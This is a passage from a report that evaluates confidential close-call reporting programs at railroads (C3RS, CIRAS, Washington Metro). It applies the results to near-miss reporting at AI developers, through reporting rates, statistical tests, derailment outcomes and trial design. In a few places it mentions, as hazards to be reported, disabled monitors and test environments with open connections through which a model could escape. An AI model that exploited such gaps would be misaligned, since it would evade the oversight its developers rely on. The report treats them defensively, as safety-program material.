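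Site 4's reports were vague and covered a narrow range of events, which frustrated the review team. The site's emphasis on immunity probably explains much of this. An employee who files to avoid discipline needs to write only enough to identify the event, and has no reason to explain causes such as a badly placed sign or a rushed briefing.

Surveys also showed that willingness to file a report fell at Site 4, from 82 percent of respondents early in the pilot to 62 percent at the end. Of those who were unwilling, 55 percent said it was too much bother, 29 percent feared punishment and 23 percent did not expect anything to change. The reporting rate hardly changed during this time, so a manager who watched only the monthly count would have missed this decline. Perhaps the people who lost interest had never filed much, while those facing discipline kept filing because they needed the protection.

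At Sites 1 and 2, willingness to report rose from about half of respondents to 83 percent, while actual reporting fell by more than a third. Stated willingness and actual reporting moved in opposite directions at all three sites with both figures. A willing employee may have nothing to report, or may feel comfortable enough to tell a supervisor instead. The 83 percent may also be too high, because it is easy to say on a survey that one would report, and people chose whether to answer.

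### Why volume is a poor target

The evidence comes from one failed site, so the evaluators conclude only that heavy reporting may be a warning sign. The number of reports also depends on things that have little to do with safety. For example, a program that protects only the person who files will tend to get more reports of the same event than one that protects the whole crew. Employees also decide what to report partly based on what the agreement protects. Speeding was the most common subject in the pilots, followed by problems with switches and minor derailments, but the evaluators warn that the most reported problem at a site may not be its biggest.

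More reports do not help if the review team cannot get through them. Site 1's team received more reports than it had time to review. Site 2 had the lowest reporting rate of the four sites, but its team had a backlog of 200 cases after the pilot.

A developer should not set a target for the number of reports. If it rewarded managers for a high count, it would get trivial reports, and if it rewarded them for a low count, staff would stop reporting.

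### How many reports contained news

A more useful count is the number of reports that told the railroad something it did not know. Sites 1, 2 and 4 together recorded 1,630 reports by type. In 720 of them (44 percent), the employee had also told the railroad directly. According to the evaluators, the railroad would not otherwise have known about the events in the other 910 (56 percent).

That figure could be too high, because a manager might have found some of those events later in a train's recorder. It could also be too low, because employees sometimes told a supervisor about an event only because the program protected them. At Site 2, crews who ran through a switch had sometimes tried to repair it themselves and kept quiet. Once the program protected them, they reported the damage, and it counted as a "known event" even though it was reported because of the program.

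More honest reporting can make a railroad look more dangerous. About 21 months into Site 1's program, recorded incidents in a category that consists mainly of run-through switches rose from an average of 0.3 a month to 2.8. Site 2 had a similar increase, and some people there thought the program was making things worse. Others had to explain that crews had stopped hiding the damage. An AI developer should expect the same misunderstanding in its first year and should warn its executives and board before the program opens.

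### What happened after the pilots

Total reports to C3RS fell 64 percent from 2019 to 2020, according to Multer and colleagues. Railroads ran fewer trains during the pandemic, which left employees with less to report. Many employees also retired or were on furlough, and the railroads lost people who knew how the program worked, including review team members and senior managers. Reporting rose from 2021 onward, but by May 2024 it was still below its 2018 peak, even though more railroads had joined.

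Most of the 13 railroads that joined during the recovery were small, so they would not have added many reports. Still, the slow recovery suggests that employees can lose the habit of reporting in a few months and take years to regain it. The same could happen at an AI developer after layoffs or a reorganization of its safety teams.

Washington Metro's program now receives very few reports. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics counted 30 rail reports in 2017 and 5 in 2024, while bus reports fell from 26 in 2019 to 5 in 2023. Rail staff filed 12 reports in 2020 and 17 in 2021, some of them about COVID-19 itself, and then only 4 in 2022. This timing fits poorly with the bureau's view that the decline is linked to the pandemic. Metro has carried out more than 90 percent of the changes its review teams recommended, so inaction by managers does not explain the decline either. Some employees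 may have used Metro's safety hotline or other channels instead.

The bureau publishes the number of reports from Metro but not the rate per eligible employee. Rail and bus staff together filed ten reports in 2023. At the lowest rate in any pilot, about 185 employees would have filed that many. Metro has 98 stations and more than 1,500 buses, so its workforce is much larger than that.

CIRAS, the British scheme, publishes a breakdown of its reports but gives fuller figures only to its members. Train crew filed the largest share in 2025/26, and considerably more of them raised concerns than before. Without other evidence, nobody can tell whether their work became more dangerous or they came to trust the scheme more. In a survey, even the members asked CIRAS for more visibility of its reporting data.

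### What an AI developer should expect

The table converts the pilots' rates into reports per month for a developer with 2,000 eligible staff and for a team of 150.

| Rate per 100 staff | 2,000 staff | 150 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 (Site 2, later) | 9 | 0.7 |
| 0.80 (Site 3, later) | 16 | 1.2 |
| 1.37 (Site 1, early) | 27 | 2.1 |
| 3.10 (Site 4) | 62 | 4.7 |

The full range is therefore about 9 to 62 reports a month for the larger group and about 1 to 5 for the smaller. Site 4 is a poor model, so 9 to 27 is a more sensible planning range for 2,000 staff.

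A review team that meets for half a day each week could manage 16 reports a month, with about an hour for each. At 62 a month, it would have about 17 minutes per report, which is too little to find out why a near miss happened.

The true number could easily fall outside the range. Railroad workers have a strong personal reason to file, because a report can save an engineer's certificate and wages. Few AI engineers face formal discipline for a forgotten setting, so they may not bother to file. If a developer received only the kind of reports that gave railroads new information, 56 percent of the total, the planning range would shrink to roughly 5 to 15 a month. This estimate is crude, since the 56 percent combines three very different sites. But people would have more to report if the program accepted hazardous conditions as well as events and counted its deadline from discovery. The first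 six months of a developer's own data will be a better guide than data from any railroad.

### Which changes could be chance

The number of reports will vary from month to month by chance. If reports come independently of one another at a steady average rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average. A developer that averages 16 reports a month should expect between 9 and 24 in about 95 percent of months, even if nothing has changed. A team of 150 that averages 1.2 reports a month will have none in about three months out of ten.

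If the counts from two periods of equal length differ by less than twice the square root of their sum, the difference could well be chance. If a developer with 2,000 staff had the same fall as Site 2, from 15 reports a month to 9, it would receive 45 reports in the quarter before the fall and 27 in the quarter after. The difference is 18, and twice the square root of 72 is about 17, so the fall is only just above the threshold. In a team of 150, the same fall would be from about three reports a quarter to two, which could easily be chance.

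To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size, the larger developer would need a little over five months of data from before the fall and the same amount from after it, while the team of 150 would need almost six years of data from each period.

By the same test, the fall in Metro's rail reports from 26 in 2018 to 16 in 2019 could have been chance, but the fall from 17 in 2021 to 4 in 2022 probably was not.

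The test assumes each report is independent, which is often untrue. If six engineers report the same broken monitor, the count rises by six for a single fault. A developer should therefore count events rather than reports when it looks for trends.

### Telling a safer workplace from a silent one

If the fall is real, the developer should first check whether staff did less of the work that produces lapses, such as running evaluations, because fewer tests mean fewer chances to get one wrong. If the amount of work has not changed, several other signs can help explain the fall.

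| What to check | If work has become safer | If staff have gone silent |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses found by random audits | Fewer | As many as before, or more |
| Share of those lapses that staff had already reported | Steady | Falling |
| Willingness to report, in an anonymous survey | Steady or rising | Falling, because of fear or a belief that nothing will change |
| Reports of events the company did not know about | Still a large share | A shrinking share, as people report only what managers have already noticed |
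| Detail in the reports | As good as before | Vaguer, with fewer answers to the custodian's questions |
| Who reports | Many teams, including people who only saw the event | A few teams, and mostly the people involved |
| What happened just before the fall | A fix for a common problem | A dispute over discipline, or new staff at the custodian |

Metro's record shows one of the warning signs, a drop in reports from people who had not experienced the event themselves. In the program's first five years, these made up about 20 percent of bus reports and 30 percent of rail reports. Since then, the Bureau of Transportation Statistics has received none from bus staff and only a few from rail staff.

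The audits are the best evidence because they do not depend on what staff choose to reveal. In an invented example, reports at a developer fall from 96 in one half-year to 58 in the next. In each period, the company checks 400 randomly chosen training and test runs for missing monitors, wrong settings and unfinished tests. In the first period, it finds 20 lapses, 10 of which staff had reported. If it finds 8 in the second, 4 of which staff had reported, lapses have become less common and staff are still reporting half of them. If it finds 19, 3 of which staff had reported, the work is no safer and staff are reporting a smaller share of the lapses.

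The custodian should do the matching and tell the company only the totals, so nobody can use the audit to work out who reported what. A company could get a cleaner measurement by planting harmless faults and seeing who reports them, but staff would probably feel tricked, and their trust matters more to the program than the data.

A team of 150 would find too few lapses for this method to work, but it can still use a survey. If 100 people answered each of two short questionnaires, a drop in willingness from 82 to 62 percent, like the one at Site 4, would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The team's monthly count might not reveal such a drop for years.

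## What the rail evaluations show about safety

Report counts and surveys can show whether employees trust a program enough to use it, but the program's purpose is to prevent accidents. The best evidence on accidents comes from the evaluation of the four C3RS pilots. Ranney and colleagues recorded fewer derailments at all four sites and credited the program with the decline at three. Their case for crediting the program is fairly good at Site 1, weaker at Site 2 and weak at Site 3.

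### How the evaluators measured accidents

Railroads had to volunteer for the program, so researchers could not randomly assign some rail yards to it and leave others as they were. The organizers recruited four railroads and failed to recruit three others. The evaluators followed each pilot for about five years and compared accident rates before and during the program, using company records that went back three or four years before it began. Those records are useful because they include accidents too small for the railroad to report to the FRA, and most derailments happen in yards and need only minor repairs.

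A before-and-after comparison can't separate the program's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. At Site 1, the evaluators could also compare the results with a second location on the same railroad, and at Site 4 they had figures for the parts of the region the program did not cover. They had no comparison data for Sites 2 and 3.

The evaluators chose which accidents to count only after asking employees and managers what the program might have affected and checking that the railroad had made the changes people mentioned. They then tested the records for those kinds of accident. The comparisons also varied by site. At Sites 1 and 4, the evaluators compared the periods before and after the first corrective action, and at Site 3, the periods before and after the program started. At Site 2, they compared periods of high and low use.

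This approach is sensible because a review team that spends its time on switches probably won't reduce back injuries, and a total of all accidents could hide a real effect on switch accidents. But the people interviewed had a rough idea of how safety had changed. If they named derailments because they had noticed fewer of them, the records would tend to show a decline whatever its cause.

Choosing the test afterwards also makes a false positive more likely. If the evaluators could pick from three kinds of accident and two dividing lines, they had six possible tests. Even if nothing had changed, the probability that at least one would pass their usual threshold of 0.025 is about 14 percent (1 − 0.975^6, if the tests are independent). They corrected for this in their safety culture survey, but describe no similar correction for the accident data.

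The evaluators were not completely independent. The Volpe Center, a research center in the US Department of Transportation, supplied staff for both the evaluation and the team that set up the pilots, though it kept the two groups separate. The FRA paid for the work, and one author worked there. However, an outside specialist in the statistics of repeated events reviewed the analysis, and the evaluators published an unflattering account of Site 4.

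### Results at the four sites

The p-value in the table is the probability of a change at least that large if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

| Site and outcome | Before, or low use | After, or high use | Change | p-value | Comparison area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1: human-factor derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | below 0.001 | +9%, easily chance |
| Site 1: monthly cost of human-factor incidents per 100,000 cars moved | $103,131 | $48,738 | −53% | 0.10 | None |
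| Site 2: derailments caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | 0.02, adjusted for snow | None |
| Site 2: injuries to transportation staff, per month | 9.29 | 7.60 | −18% | 0.003 | None |
| Site 3: yard derailments per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% | 0.030 | None |
| Site 3: discipline hearings per month | 3.3 | 2.0 | −39% | below 0.001 | None |
| Site 4: all derailments per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | below 0.01 | −40% |
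| Site 4: human-factor derailments per year | 3.8 | 2.2 | −41% | 0.12 | −39% |

Site 4 best shows why the evaluations needed a comparison area, because without one the program could have looked successful there. Human-factor derailments at the site fell by 41 percent, the same as at Site 1, and total derailments fell by about a third. But derailments fell just as fast in the comparison area, where the program did not operate, and the evaluators concluded that C3RS had made no difference. That conclusion is a little too firm for human-factor derailments. The test statistics imply about 16 of them before and 11 after, which would fit anything from a halving to a doubling relative to the comparison area.

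Derailments in that area fell by 40 percent without C3RS. Traffic may have declined or the track may have improved, but the evaluators had no traffic figures for Site 4 and could not check. A decline half as large, from causes other than C3RS, would account for all of the improvement at Site 3 and much of the improvement at Site 2.

Ranney and colleagues are most confident in the derailment results because the same improvement appeared at three sites. That argument would be more persuasive if derailments had not changed at the site where the program failed.

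The evaluators also checked whether protection from discipline made employees careless. Derailments did not rise at any of the four sites. A general decline could still hide a small increase in carelessness, but these figures show no evidence of one.

The evaluators could not measure the program's effect on speeding, the most common subject of reports, so nobody knows whether speeding became less common at the pilot sites. An earlier study had counted how many engineers lost their certificates, but C3RS lowers that number even if speeding doesn't change, because it protects the certificates of people who report.

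### Two routes to fewer derailments

In the first route, which the program's designers intended, the railroad fixes causes that the review team has found. Site 1 installed a camera in the yard and put reflective targets on switches so crews could see which way they were set. It also introduced a policy to make sure crews removed derails, devices that deliberately throw runaway cars off the track, before moving a train over them. Derailments and switching problems made up 26 percent of the cases that the four review teams analyzed, and about a third at the two sites with the largest declines.

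The second route is quicker and needs no analysis. Interviewees at Site 2 said that crews who ran through a switch used to repair it secretly, and that because they were not trained for the work, the repairs sometimes failed and the next train derailed. Once C3RS protected them, crews told a supervisor, and a qualified person repaired the switch immediately.

At Site 2, most of the benefit probably came through the second route. The review team there also proposed ways to stop crews from running through switches, but it was unsure whether these worked, because crews kept doing it. If the interviewees are right, the railroad benefited mainly from its promise not to punish people. The custodian's secrecy contributed little, since the crew had to tell a supervisor about the switch anyway.

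An AI developer has many hazards of this kind. A switched-off monitor, or a test environment with an open internet connection, makes every later run dangerous until someone corrects it. An engineer who is afraid to report the hazard may try to fix it without telling anyone and miss part of the problem.

### Could something else explain Site 1?

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop in derailments at Site 1. The test statistics imply about 205 derailments in the three and a half years before the first corrective action and 137 in the four and three-quarter years after it. Site 1's derailment rate ended about 46 percent below where it would have been if it had followed the comparison site's slight rise, with a range of roughly 27 to 60 percent once random variation is taken into account.

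Site 1 started from a much worse position, with a rate of 4.85 against the comparison site's 2.15, and its final rate was still higher than the comparison site's. Yards tend to improve without help after an unusually bad run, but 205 derailments are too many for bad luck alone to have inflated the rate by more than about 14 percent. Site 1 more likely had some obvious problems to fix. A yard that is already fairly safe is unlikely to cut its derailments by 41 percent.

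A more serious problem is that Site 1 had another safety program for at least part of the same period. Such overlaps were common. C3RS was only one of four approaches to changing safety culture that the Volpe Center lists as coming out of FRA research between 1998 and 2012. Ranney and colleagues reply that the comparison site belonged to the same service unit, under the same senior manager, and had a similar number of staff and trains. Site 1 improved and the comparison site did not, so they argue that C3RS had an effect of its own.

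This reply works only if the rival program also operated at the comparison site. That seems unlikely, because the evaluators rejected the only other candidate for having a competing safety initiative. If the site they chose had none, they compared a yard with both programs to a yard with neither, and either program, or both together, could have caused the difference.

A change in how accidents were classified could also have reduced the count of human-factor derailments without reducing derailments overall. A derailment counts as human-factor when the railroad's own investigators name an employee's action as the primary cause. C3RS teaches people to look beyond the employee's mistake, so investigators at Site 1 might have started to blame the track or the equipment more often. Figures for all derailments would settle the matter, but Site 1's managers believed the program could influence only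 human-factor derailments and did not provide figures for other types.

The real decline may also have been larger than the recorded one, because employees who no longer fear punishment report more small accidents, as they did with run-through switches.

The fall in costs adds little evidence because it could easily be chance, and the evaluators call it intriguing but not convincing. They also left out one month in which a single derailment caused more than $2 million in damage, roughly twenty times the earlier monthly average. Excluding such an outlier is normal statistical practice, but preventing rare and very expensive accidents is a large part of what a safety program is for, and these data cannot show whether C3RS does so.

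I would still count Site 1 as real evidence that something the railroad did made the yard safer, with C3RS as a likely contributor.

### Snow and "high use" at Site 2

Site 2's figures are harder to interpret. For derailments, the evaluators counted a month as "high use" if employees had sent C3RS at least one report of a run-through switch. All other months counted as "low use", including almost four years before the program and seven scattered months during it. The evaluators chose this definition because interviewees had said that prompt reports of damaged switches prevented derailments.

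A month's group therefore depends on its reports, which could distort the result in either direction. In a month when crews run through many switches, both reports and derailments are more likely, which makes the program look worse than it is. But if a damaged switch derails a train before anybody reports it, the crew may no longer have a near miss to report. The derailment could then cause the month to count as low use, which makes the program look better than it is.

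Ranney and colleagues point out that derailments returned to their old level during the months of low use. They liken the program to exercise, which works only while one keeps doing it, and not to a vaccine. The idea is plausible but rests on very few derailments. In seven months, the old rate would produce between five and six derailments and the improved rate about four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

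Snow complicates things further. The program's years were unusually snowy, and snow can cause derailments, so the evaluators adjusted for it with this model:

ln(μ) = −0.248 + ln(s) − 0.702u + 0.004su

Here μ is the expected number of derailments in a month, s is the month's snowfall in millimeters plus a small constant, and u is 1 in a month of high use and 0 otherwise. The important coefficient, −0.702, corresponds to about 50 percent fewer derailments (e^−0.702 ≈ 0.50). The evaluators concluded that the decline would have been close to 50 percent if the snow had not been worse.

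The model fixes the coefficient of ln(s) at 1, which makes derailments proportional to snowfall, so it predicts almost none in a month without snow. That can't be quite right, because crews also run through switches in July. If derailments rise with snowfall, but less than proportionally, the true decline is probably between the raw 30 percent and the adjusted 50 percent.

The published equation must also contain an error. With 100 millimeters of snow (about four inches) and low use, it predicts 78 derailments in a month at a site that averaged fewer than one. The error may be only in the stated units, but an outsider cannot reproduce the result from what the evaluators published.

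The adjustment matters because the raw difference is not very convincing. The monthly rates imply about 43 derailments in the low-use months and 25 in the high-use months. Given the lengths of the two periods, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in six.

The fall in injuries is based on much larger numbers, about 585 injuries in one period and 264 in the other. For injuries, the evaluators defined low use differently, as the years before the program plus a stretch of more than a year when the railroad was not carrying out fixes that might prevent injuries. Members of the review team helped decide which fixes counted. One example was better job safety briefings, which could reasonably protect people in many situations. When the fixes stopped, injuries returned to about their old level.

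That pattern is suggestive, but the fixes stopped partly because many members of the review team left at once, and other outside pressures slowed the program at the same time. Whatever disrupted the program may also have made the work more dangerous. Injuries did not fall at Site 3 or Site 4. Site 1 did not supply injury data because its managers saw too little connection between injuries and the fixes they had made.

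### Site 3, hearings and attitudes

Site 3's p-value of 0.030 narrowly missed the threshold, and a test that allowed for a rise as well as a fall would have given about 0.06. The evaluators argue that a smaller effect would be expected at Site 3 because it had a lower "dose", meaning fewer reports and fixes related to derailments than Sites 1 and 2. Their figures are consistent with a smaller effect, but also with no effect. Site 3 also had another safety program and no comparison site, and its employees could not report minor derailments to C3RS.

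The decline in discipline hearings is certain, but it doesn't show whether safety improved, because a railroad that promises not to punish people who report will naturally hold fewer hearings. Fewer hearings do save money. Interviewees estimated that a hearing costs about $10,000, and Site 3 held 89 fewer than it would have at its earlier rate, which saved about $156,000 a year. That is less than the cost of the review team at Site 2, which a manager there put at $240,000 or more a year.

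Employees' opinions of their supervisors improved at all four sites, but only the three sites credited with safety gains improved on any measure of how employees saw the organization or its senior managers. The evaluators suggest that employees took better safety as a sign of management's commitment, which may be true. But opinions of supervisors improved even at Site 4, where the program failed, so a developer should not rely on better survey scores instead of counting accidents.

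The pilots also had help that later members lacked. The evaluators regularly briefed each site on which fixes it had made and whether accidents were falling, information the sites often did not have themselves. To some extent, the results therefore reflect C3RS combined with free outside analysis.

### Participating railroads compared with the rest

After the pilots, each railroad had to measure its own results, and few did. So when Multer and colleagues evaluated the wider program in 2024, they relied on an FRA comparison of accident rates per million train-miles at railroads inside and outside the program. Participating railroads had lower rates in some cases, but not consistently over time, and the comparison could not account for other safety measures the railroads had taken.

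This is disappointing for the program, but it isn't evidence that C3RS doesn't work, because the two groups of railroads are very different. *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that only 23 of nearly 800 American railroads belonged to C3RS in August 2022. Most of the members carried passengers, and none of the largest freight railroads belonged. A passenger railroad that runs on a timetable and a freight railroad that mainly sorts cars in yards will have different accident rates whatever reporting system they use.

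Some railroads outside the program also told GAO that they had their own similar reporting systems, so the comparison was partly between different reporting systems.

The measure was also a poor match for the program. The FRA's public database leaves out most of the small yard accidents that declined in the pilots. A railroad's total also includes accidents in departments whose employees may not have been eligible to report. An effect as large as the one at Site 1, limited to one kind of derailment in one department, could easily go undetected in that total.

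More recent work has not tested whether the programs reduce accidents either. The eight participating railroads that GAO interviewed mentioned better safety information and a better safety culture, but these were the opinions of companies that had chosen to join and stay. The Federal Railroad Administration designed its 2026 evaluation of a large freight railroad's pilot to document how the program was set up and to give the participants feedback.

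### Evidence from Britain, transit and aviation

CIRAS, the British scheme, has run longer than C3RS, but the claims for its effect on accidents are weaker. The University of Strathclyde makes the fullest set of claims in *Improved railway safety through the implementation of a confidential incident reporting*, which it wrote to demonstrate the impact of its own research. CIRAS received 2,228 reports between 2008 and 2012. About a third contained safety information that was new to the company, and 45 percent led to what the university calls tangible safety improvements.

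The individual cases are believable. For example, after a report about the danger of trains passing a red signal at platform 9 of London's Liverpool Street station, managers reviewed the signals there and changed their procedures. The percentages are harder to trust. In 2008–09, CIRAS negotiated 32 changes from more than 300 reports, or about one in ten. By 2011–12, half of 855 reports led to "positive action." Companies may have become far more responsive in three years, but CIRAS may also have started counting smaller actions.

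The university also cites a fall in potentially severe cases of trains passing red signals, from 43 in 2003–04 to nine in 2011–12. It credits the 2008 expansion of CIRAS to everyone who worked on the railway, but the figures start several years earlier. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the decline CIRAS caused. Independent market research into the scheme's effectiveness, summarized in slides that the Federal Railroad Administration published, drew on 70 interviews with rail staff and found that awareness of CIRAS was high, which is necessary for the scheme to prevent accidents but far from proof that it does.

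The published accounts of Washington Metro's program and of the 19 American transit agencies in the National Academies study mostly describe reports, fixes and working arrangements. They don't compare accident rates with and without a program.

An AI developer can't use aviation's history to estimate how much near-miss reporting improves safety. People often cite aviation as proof that such reporting works, and GAO also describes the approach as successful there. It would be surprising if more than two million reports had prevented nothing, and flying has become much safer since 1976. But NASA's system opened to the whole country at once, which left no similar group of American airlines outside it to compare against, and aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved in the same decades.

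### Do near misses and accidents have the same causes?

Because outcome studies are inconclusive, much of the case for near-miss reporting depends on an older idea, the common cause hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, near misses and serious accidents have the same causes, so removing the causes of near misses also prevents accidents. H. W. Heinrich proposed it in 1931 with little supporting evidence, and the planners of C3RS used his pyramid of accidents.

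The pyramid shows that minor events are more common than serious ones, but this could be true even if the two were unrelated, so it does not establish the hypothesis. In an office, for example, paper cuts far outnumber electrocutions, but preventing paper cuts would not prevent electrocutions. In the 1980 edition of Heinrich's book, published after his death, his co-authors Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos rejected the hypothesis because it confused the causes of frequent events with the causes of severe ones.

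Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, tested it on 240 events at one British railway company. Wright, who had helped develop CIRAS, read the account of each event and coded its causes, 750 in total, under 21 headings such as training or procedures. Wright then compared how often each cause appeared in accidents that killed or injured someone, accidents that caused only damage, and near misses.

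Eighteen of the 21 causes did not differ significantly. The three that did were training, procedures and knowledge-based errors (mistakes people make when they have to reason through an unfamiliar situation). Wright called this "qualified support" for the hypothesis.

The qualification should be a large one, because the company and the researcher had investigated the three kinds of event in different ways.

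| Source of the account | How people investigated | Deaths or injuries | Damage only | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal inquiry | A panel, usually four or five managers and a union representative, interviewed witnesses and studied technical evidence | 17 | 18 | 11 |
| Inquiry into a train passing a red signal | A manager interviewed the driver and wrote a brief report | 0 | 7 | 81 |
| Confidential report to CIRAS | Wright interviewed the driver | 0 | 0 | 106 |

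All the injury cases came from formal inquiries, and almost all the near misses came from much shorter investigations. Managers investigating a passed signal often stopped once they had found a human or technical cause, without asking about the organization. The recorded role of training and procedures may therefore differ between accidents and near misses only because the formal panels asked about them more often. Drivers also had a reason to be defensive, because the company took them off driving duties after three passed signals.

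The lack of a significant difference for the other 18 causes is also weak evidence that they are equally common in near misses and accidents. If a cause contributed to 30 percent of near misses and 50 percent of accidents with injuries, the difference would be important, but a comparison of 198 near misses with only 17 injury accidents would detect it about 40 percent of the time. Wright also had to leave out inquiries with too little information, sometimes because the key witness had died, and those accidents may have had different causes from the rest.

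Two later studies add a little evidence. *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2005) also compared accidents and near misses at one British company, so its data may overlap with the thesis. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) used records of trains passing red signals in the Netherlands and found the same pattern of causes whether or not an accident followed. This result is more reassuring, but a match was more likely here because every event began with a train passing a red signal, and whether it then hit something may have depended mostly on where the other trains were.

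The hypothesis is therefore most believable when the near miss and the accident differ only by luck. It is more doubtful when a company collects many small lapses of one kind to learn about a disaster of another kind. For example, reducing minor derailments in a yard would not necessarily make it less likely that a broken axle derails a chemical train at full speed.

Reporting some near misses is useful even if the hypothesis is false. A damaged switch can itself lead to a derailment, so repairing it helps whether or not derailments and near misses generally have the same causes. Similarly, if an engineer reports an open connection in a test environment and somebody closes it, no model can escape through it.

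AI developers should be more cautious about the patterns in their reports. Knowledge-based errors, which people make in unfamiliar situations, were one of the three causes that differed in Wright's study, and people who train new kinds of models are often in such situations. A developer with a hundred reports of shortened tests would learn a lot about why staff shorten tests, but might learn very little about how it could lose control of a model. There is also no set of past catastrophes whose causes it could compare with those in the reports.

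## Running a trial and deciding whether to continue

Site 1, a freight railroad, left C3RS a few years after its trial ended, even though its human-factor derailments had fallen by 41 percent. Site 4, also a freight railroad, where the program had failed, left as soon as its trial was over. The passenger railroads, Sites 2 and 3, stayed. An AI developer needs a trial long enough to show whether near-miss reporting works, and terms that will keep the program running for that long.

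### Why the two freight railroads left

Managers and workers at Site 1 considered their trial a success and planned to continue, according to Ranney and colleagues, but they disagreed with the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) about how to handle the data. After the trials, the FRA made NASA the custodian for every site and wanted edited reports from all members in a national database. Both managers and unions at Site 1 feared that outsiders could identify the railroad, and perhaps the employee, behind a report. The site's waiver expired, and the parties could not agree on new terms. When the railroad later considered rejoining, its managers also objected to protecting known events.

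Local union members at Site 4 wanted a rule requiring every crew member who sought protection to file a report. The site left the program after national union officials rejected the rule. By then, the program had lost its senior sponsor, and one employee had lost six months of work after managers disciplined him over an offense connected with his report.

The sample clause given earlier also protects colleagues who answer the custodian's questions, so the review team can get several accounts of an event without requiring everyone to file.

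The union official Cassity (2026), in *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*, gives a simpler explanation for both departures. He writes that Union Pacific and Canadian Pacific left because they could not discipline workers for the most common events. Cassity writes as an advocate, and the evaluators' account only partly supports him, since they mention that objection only at Site 1 and only after that site had left.

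The evaluators also rated 35 aspects of how each site ran its program. Site 4 received 12 ratings of "poor", while the two sites that stayed received none. The ratings partly measure whether a program lasted, which makes them less useful for predicting it. One of the 35 aspects was whether the parties had managed to renegotiate their agreement, and the sites that left scored badly on it more or less by definition.

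Passenger railroads may also have had stronger reasons to stay. Several had fatal accidents during those years and were under pressure to take visible steps on safety. Four sites are too few to separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of the programs' quality.

Across the wider program, Multer and colleagues found that the remaining threats were staff turnover, limited resources and managers who did not treat the program as their own.

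### The freight trial that the FRA evaluated in 2026

In July 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration published an evaluation of a newer trial, which covered engineers and conductors at three terminals of a large, unnamed freight railroad. The railroad planned to run the trial for 12 months but later extended it to about 18 so that it would end at the same time as a trial for a third group of workers. The extension is therefore little evidence of how well the program was doing.

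The evaluators collected their information during the first nine months, so some of the wariness they found among employees may have faded later. The number of reports varied by terminal, and many reports had too little detail for the review teams to analyze easily.

The railroad introduced the program over just two days, so the training missed employees who were off duty and everyone hired afterwards. The review teams later set aside time to talk to employees directly.

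Fixes also tended to stay at the terminal that made them. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and updated it at its own terminal. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably used the same terms, but it had not proposed a wider change. Each team handled only its own terminal's reports and may not have had the authority to change anything elsewhere. People at the railroad also thought it could not afford a separate team for every terminal if the program grew.

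An AI developer could easily repeat this mistake. If the evaluation team corrects a misleading results page, the cybersecurity team may still be using an old copy. The program manager should ask where else each problem might exist and record the answer before closing the case.

### Which large freight railroads take part now

The unnamed railroad is probably Norfolk Southern, whose 2024 agreement had the same scope and length. AJOT, a freight trade journal, listed the agreement's terminals as Atlanta, Elkhart in Indiana, and Roanoke in Virginia. SMART-TD's *Joint pilot program encourages railroaders to confidentially report safety concerns* (2024) described Norfolk Southern as the only large freight railroad in the program in February 2024.

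The trial's status in December 2026 is unclear. Eighteen months from the signing would have been August 2025, but the evaluation published in July 2026 says the railroad had yet to decide about the future. Cassity wrote in February 2026 that the large railroads had withdrawn their 2023 promise to join, and he expected the FRA to offer them a weaker program. None of these accounts mentions a large freight railroad that has made C3RS permanent.

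Norfolk Southern's trial was small, covering about 1,000 workers, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *USDOT and FRA Continue Pressing on Rail Safety* (2024). The department hoped that the other large railroads would bring in more than 100,000. The program is doing better elsewhere. Cassity counts more than 25 railroads that have adopted it, and NASA has received over 30,000 reports since 2011.

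### A trial for an AI developer

The plan below is for a developer with 2,000 eligible staff, divided into four groups of about 500.

| When | Step |
|---|---|
| Nine months before opening | Appoint a senior sponsor and a deputy |
| Eight to three months before | Negotiate and sign the agreement |
| Six months before to opening | Hire and test the custodian; audit past work to get a baseline |
| Last month before opening | Train the first group and its managers |
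| Opening | Accept reports from the first group |
| Within two months | Publish the first fixes |
| Months 6, 12 and 18 | Review how the program is running, then train and add another group |
| Month 36 | Decide whether to continue |

The sponsor should be an executive with authority over both research and engineering, because many fixes will require one department to do work for another. Sites 1, 2 and 3 each had a senior supporter with influence across the whole railroad. The executive's deputy should attend from the beginning so that the program still has a sponsor if the executive leaves.

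The agreement has to settle the questions that later led the freight railroads to withdraw. It should state who outside the company may see edited reports, what happens if the custodian changes, and how the parties can amend the terms. If the company eventually wants to share reports with other developers, it should tell staff before they file any.

The custodian could practice by editing twenty invented reports and asking managers to guess which team or person each one describes. If they guess well, the custodian needs to edit more heavily before it handles a real report.

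Starting with 500 people gives the review team time to learn. At the reporting rates in the better pilots, the team would receive two to seven reports a month. The first group should include the people who run tests and the engineers who maintain the systems they use, since each often sees problems that only the other can fix.

Everyone in a group needs an hour of training during work hours, and new employees need it in their first week. Managers should attend too, because many managers at the freight railroad knew as little about the program as their staff did.

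The first fixes can be minor, such as a clearer label on a settings page, as long as staff see them soon. If few reports arrive, the review team can start with a lapse that the company already knows about.

### Why one year is probably too short

The FRA required each original pilot to last five years because it expected a site to need that long to run the program well. Some useful changes came late. At Site 1, the rise in recorded run-through switches began about 21 months after the program opened, so a one-year trial would have missed it.

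A short trial can also create distrust that then affects its results. Engineers who expect the program to end next year have little reason to report their own mistakes. Reports from the last few months will lead to fixes only after the trial has ended, too late to check whether they worked.

Managers are more likely to agree to a short trial. Three years is also a long time at an AI developer, where the models, the tools and much of the organization may change. A reasonable compromise is to guarantee the program for three years but review its procedures every six months. During those three years, the company should give up its right under the sample clause to close the program on 30 days' notice, except on the grounds set out at the end of this section.

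### Staff time and cost

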